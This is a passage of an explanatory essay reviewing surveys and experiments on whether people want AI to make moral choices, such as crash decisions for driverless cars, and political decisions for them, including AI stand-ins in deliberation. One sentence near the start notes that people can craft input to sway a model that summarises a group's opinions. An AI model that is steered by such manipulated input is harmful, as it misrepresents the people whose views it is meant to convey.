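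Other agents represent politicians. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for members of the Swiss parliament from their legislative records, then had agents from the same party deliberate and produce joint statements. He compared these with the parties' official communications to see which covered more of the differences of opinion within a party. This is a useful test of whether a summary hides disagreement, but it can't show that a particular politician would have agreed to what her agent said. Systems that accept free text also have a security problem, because people can craft input to sway a model that summarises a group's opinions.

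## Surveys: what people want machines to decide, and whether they consent

In a survey, researchers can ask people what choice an AI should make, or whether an AI should make the choice at all. Someone may think a self-driving car should hit one person instead of five, but still object to a carmaker programming rules about whom to hit.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors see two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident and click on the one they prefer. For example, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either hit the people crossing the road or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) hoped the results would help develop principles for machine ethics that people around the world could accept.

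Awad and colleagues gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories about who a driverless car should spare in a crash. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents cared little whether the car had to swerve or stay on course, which surprised the researchers, according to *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*.

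The countries fell into three main clusters, and their differences were related to their institutions and cultures. For instance, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster that included many Asian countries. Cars programmed to follow the worldwide average would therefore not match people's preferences in some countries.

Anyone who found the website could take part, and visitors were disproportionately young, male and educated. Collecting forty million decisions makes random error tiny but doesn't correct this bias. A random sample of a few thousand adults would be better evidence of what people in a country think.

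The task itself may also have created some of the preferences. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) note that people seemed to want cars to kill men, the old and the poor before women, the young and the rich. They argue that this result comes from making people choose between two victims. When they let people choose equal treatment, most did. A system that learned from the original answers, like Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, could therefore discriminate by age or sex on behalf of people who would prefer equal treatment.

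### Approving of a car without wanting to ride in it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) asked people about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Respondents approved of these cars and wanted other people to buy them, but they preferred a car for themselves that would protect its passengers at all costs.

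Suppose an accident will kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians. Someone who doesn't know which of the eleven people she will be has a 10 in 11 chance of being a pedestrian, so even a selfish person would want the car to sacrifice the passenger. A car buyer, however, knows that she will usually be the passenger. One of the two questions therefore puts respondents behind the veil of ignorance, while the one about buying a car does not.

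Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents disapproved of a law that would require every self-driving car to sacrifice its passengers to save more people, and said it would make them less willing to buy one. If they sincerely wanted everyone to have such cars and only objected to being the only person who takes the risk, they should have welcomed the law. So at least some of their approval seems to have depended on other people taking the risk.

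An answer that has no consequences for the person giving it is therefore weak evidence of what she wants done on her behalf. Economists pay people based on their choices in dictator games for much the same reason. But saying "I wouldn't buy that car" has no consequences either, so the survey can't show what the same people would do at a dealership.

Defenders of these surveys can reply that the surveys have a more modest purpose. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes them as helping manufacturers and regulators understand what might undermine trust in driverless cars. If people approve of a car they won't ride in, a regulator needs to know that before writing the rules. This defence justifies using surveys to predict how people will react, but it gives less support to Awad and colleagues' hope of finding acceptable principles.

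People answering a survey with nothing at stake may judge more fairly than buyers thinking about their own safety. Their answers could therefore be a better guide to a rule for all cars than to the cars they would choose for themselves. A system that sets rules for everyone has more reason to follow those answers, while a system that acts for one person has more reason to follow what that person would choose for herself.

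### Whether people would let an AI decide

Most Americans seem to accept AI for analysis but not for governing. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), based on a June 2025 survey of American adults, found that 74% thought AI should play at least a small role in weather forecasting, while 60% opposed any role for it in decisions about how to govern the country, as Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American citizens, 73% opposed AI recommending how people should vote and 8% supported it.

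People also object to AI making decisions about individuals. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About half said AI should have no part in these decisions. The opponents include AI users, since 72% of respondents had used a major AI tool.

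*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on how much control people want to keep. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and about 1,500 others in summer 2023. Respondents chose the best way to make seven kinds of decision, from identifying fake news to releasing prisoners. The table shows the average across all seven.

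| Best way to make the decision | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides independently | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

In 2023, about two-thirds of people surveyed wanted decisions to be made by some combination of humans and AI. Their answers depended heavily on the stakes. Only about 3% thought AI should decide without oversight whether to stop a patient's therapy, while many more accepted this for detecting fake news. The exact percentages may no longer hold, because the survey predates today's AI systems and opinion moved noticeably in the 17 months between its two waves.

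One poll seems to contradict the rest. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a survey of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 in autumn 2025. In it, 41% supported and 49% opposed a proposal to take power away from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system control of most public policy. The Heartland Institute, an advocacy group that sponsored the poll, called the result a dangerous trajectory.

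Young people may be keener on AI, but the wording probably matters too. The proposal left out an AI that only gives advice, which was the most popular choice in the Swiss survey. As with the Moral Machine, people who dislike both alternatives can still be recorded as supporting one. There is also some evidence that enthusiasm in polls doesn't turn into votes. Gudiño-Rosero cites an earlier survey in which 25% of respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, but notes that a candidate called AI Mayor received only 516 votes in a 2022 election.

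### Thinking AI would decide better

The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on the public's constitution, regularly surveys people around the world about AI. In a round with 1,103 people from 69 countries, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide for them. About half chose to decide for themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues.

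These questions concern different levels of government, so the gap between 36.6% and 3.7% doesn't measure reluctance alone. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so people seem to object more to giving up the decision than to AI in particular. The 3.7% figure counts only first choices. When asked about specific tasks, 26.6% were comfortable with an AI representing their arguments and 9.5% with one attending a meeting in their place.

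The survey also asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. If these people mean what they say, making the AI more accurate wouldn't change their minds. The sample came from an online panel and two-thirds were under 35, so it can't represent the world's population. However, one might expect such a group to welcome AI more than most people do.

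### The chance to override

People are more willing to delegate when they can stop or reverse a decision. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes an earlier round with about 1,000 people, in which around eight in ten preferred an AI that asks permission before it handles money, suggests medical actions or organises family logistics, even if it works more slowly. Participants in Lee and colleagues' food-donation project were also glad that a staff member would make the final decision.

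Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested the effect of losing that chance. They had 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, and others had an AI doing it, with clear benefits. The rest used the AI version but also warned that the state would become unable to manage without the AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

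The version with only benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7. With any of the warnings, that sense rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below the level for human officials. About two-thirds of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

The effect may be partly a reaction to bad news of any kind. None of the descriptions warned that human officials can also be hard to challenge. None promised an AI whose decisions people could easily reverse either, so the experiment shows that losing the chance to override decisions makes people uneasy, but not how much guaranteeing that chance would reassure them.

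### What people think after trying a stand-in

Few of these respondents had ever had an AI represent them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) notes that most research measures what people intend to do or say they do, and much less of it observes them relying on AI for important decisions.

An exception is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), in which 746 Americans tried an AI stand-in. Each participant helped divide an AI safety budget between four priorities three times, by a different method each time. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an AI interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own.

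On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated speaking for themselves at 7.6, having a stand-in at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1. The next table gives the advantage of the first two methods over the single AI, in standard deviations, on the study's four measures.

| Measure | Stand-in | Speaking for oneself | Share of the gap the stand-in closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, comparing all three methods | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
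| Satisfaction questionnaire after each method | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction during each method | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues highlight the 68% and the 82%, but the stand-in does less well on the other two measures. Its fairness rating did not differ significantly from that for speaking in person. Participants generally agreed that their stand-in had represented their opinions accurately, and these judgments explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion".

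The exercise was low-stakes, and the alternative was a discussion with AI agents. People split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare a stand-in with a discussion among humans. That comparison was hypothetical, so a trial with groups of real people could come out differently.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

If a neighbour correctly guesses how you would vote and fills in your ballot, the count is the same as if you had voted. He has still committed fraud, because you never gave him the right to vote for you, which is called *authorisation*. *Accountability* means you can make whoever acts for you answer for what they do, and replace them if you don't like the answer. The outcome test in Jarrett and colleagues' theory doesn't check for authorisation or accountability.

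Lazar and Manuali value democracy partly because it keeps power under the control of a process to which every citizen has an equal right to contribute, even though some people will always have more power than others. They also value political participation for its own sake, and say nobody can develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI agent.

They have two further objections, which apply even to stand-ins that work well. First, a stand-in extrapolates from what the person it represents already thinks, so she may never meet the people who would have changed her mind. Second, the losing side has less reason to accept the result, because nobody can reproduce or inspect how a language model produced the decision, whereas people who lose an ordinary majority vote can understand why they lost.

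The evidence for the first objection is limited so far. In Anthis and colleagues' study, people changed their preferred budget by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when a stand-in spoke for them, a significant but small difference. But the study didn't include other people, and Lazar and Manuali care about citizens coming to understand one another, which a change in a budget can't measure.

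The second objection is strongest when a model combines everyone's opinions into one decision. If each person instead has a stand-in that votes, anyone can check the count, but not whether their opponents' stand-ins voted as those opponents would have. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the related point that voters decide for themselves how to express their preferences as a vote, whereas an AI interprets their words in ways that are hard to follow.

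If the stand-ins argue before they decide, citizens with the same right to take part could also have unequal influence because of their prompts or the models they use. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the budget if its principal told it to write more or cooperate less. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other models.

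### The case for being represented anyway

Defenders of AI stand-ins reply that, without them, citizens would rarely make an informed decision themselves. Anthis and colleagues point out that legislatures pass thousands of laws and people have little time to research them. Other people already decide most of these questions on citizens' behalf. Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent voters badly, and that AI agents could surely follow their principals' preferences more faithfully. They say the experiment is worth running, but conclude that AI representatives seem a bad idea on first principles.

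A personal stand-in might also have clearer authorisation than a member of parliament. A citizen may have voted against her member and can't remove him until the next election, but she could choose her own stand-in, check its votes and switch it off. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that doctors, lawyers and advisers have professional responsibilities and clients who can challenge them, while with an AI there may be nobody to hold liable. They also warn that human supervision can turn into routine approval. A citizen who uses a stand-in because she has no time for politics probably won't have time to check its votes either.

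This makes a stand-in easier to defend for decisions a citizen would otherwise have ignored than for those she would have made herself. Anthis and colleagues similarly recommend using stand-ins to extend people's participation instead of replacing it.

### What more surveys could settle

One factual question in this dispute is whether losers accept a decision made by stand-ins. Researchers could test this by adapting an experiment from *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026). People voted on contested proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and saw a simulated result. They then said how far they trusted the decision and whether they would abide by it. A new version could tell some participants that stand-ins had cast the votes, and let some of them override their own stand-in. If losers accepted stand-ins' decisions as readily as those made by people's own votes, Lazar and Manuali's second objection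 would be much weaker.

Losing a simulated vote has no real consequences, however, so this would have the same weakness as asking people about cars they will never ride in. A club or residents' association that let its members use stand-ins for real decisions would provide better evidence. Researchers could see how often members checked or overrode their stand-ins, and whether the members became less interested in the issues over time.

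Surveys can't settle whether taking part in politics is valuable in itself, or whether a majority can authorise an AI to decide for people who refuse. A quarter of the Swiss respondents in 2023 wanted humans to decide without any AI. Letting each person choose whether to have an AI stand-in would respect that wish, but a single system deciding for the whole country would override it.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A user who lets an AI divide money between her and a stranger has given it permission to decide what happens to her share, but the stranger has not agreed to anything. Pedestrians in front of a self-driving car have not agreed to let it make decisions that affect them either.
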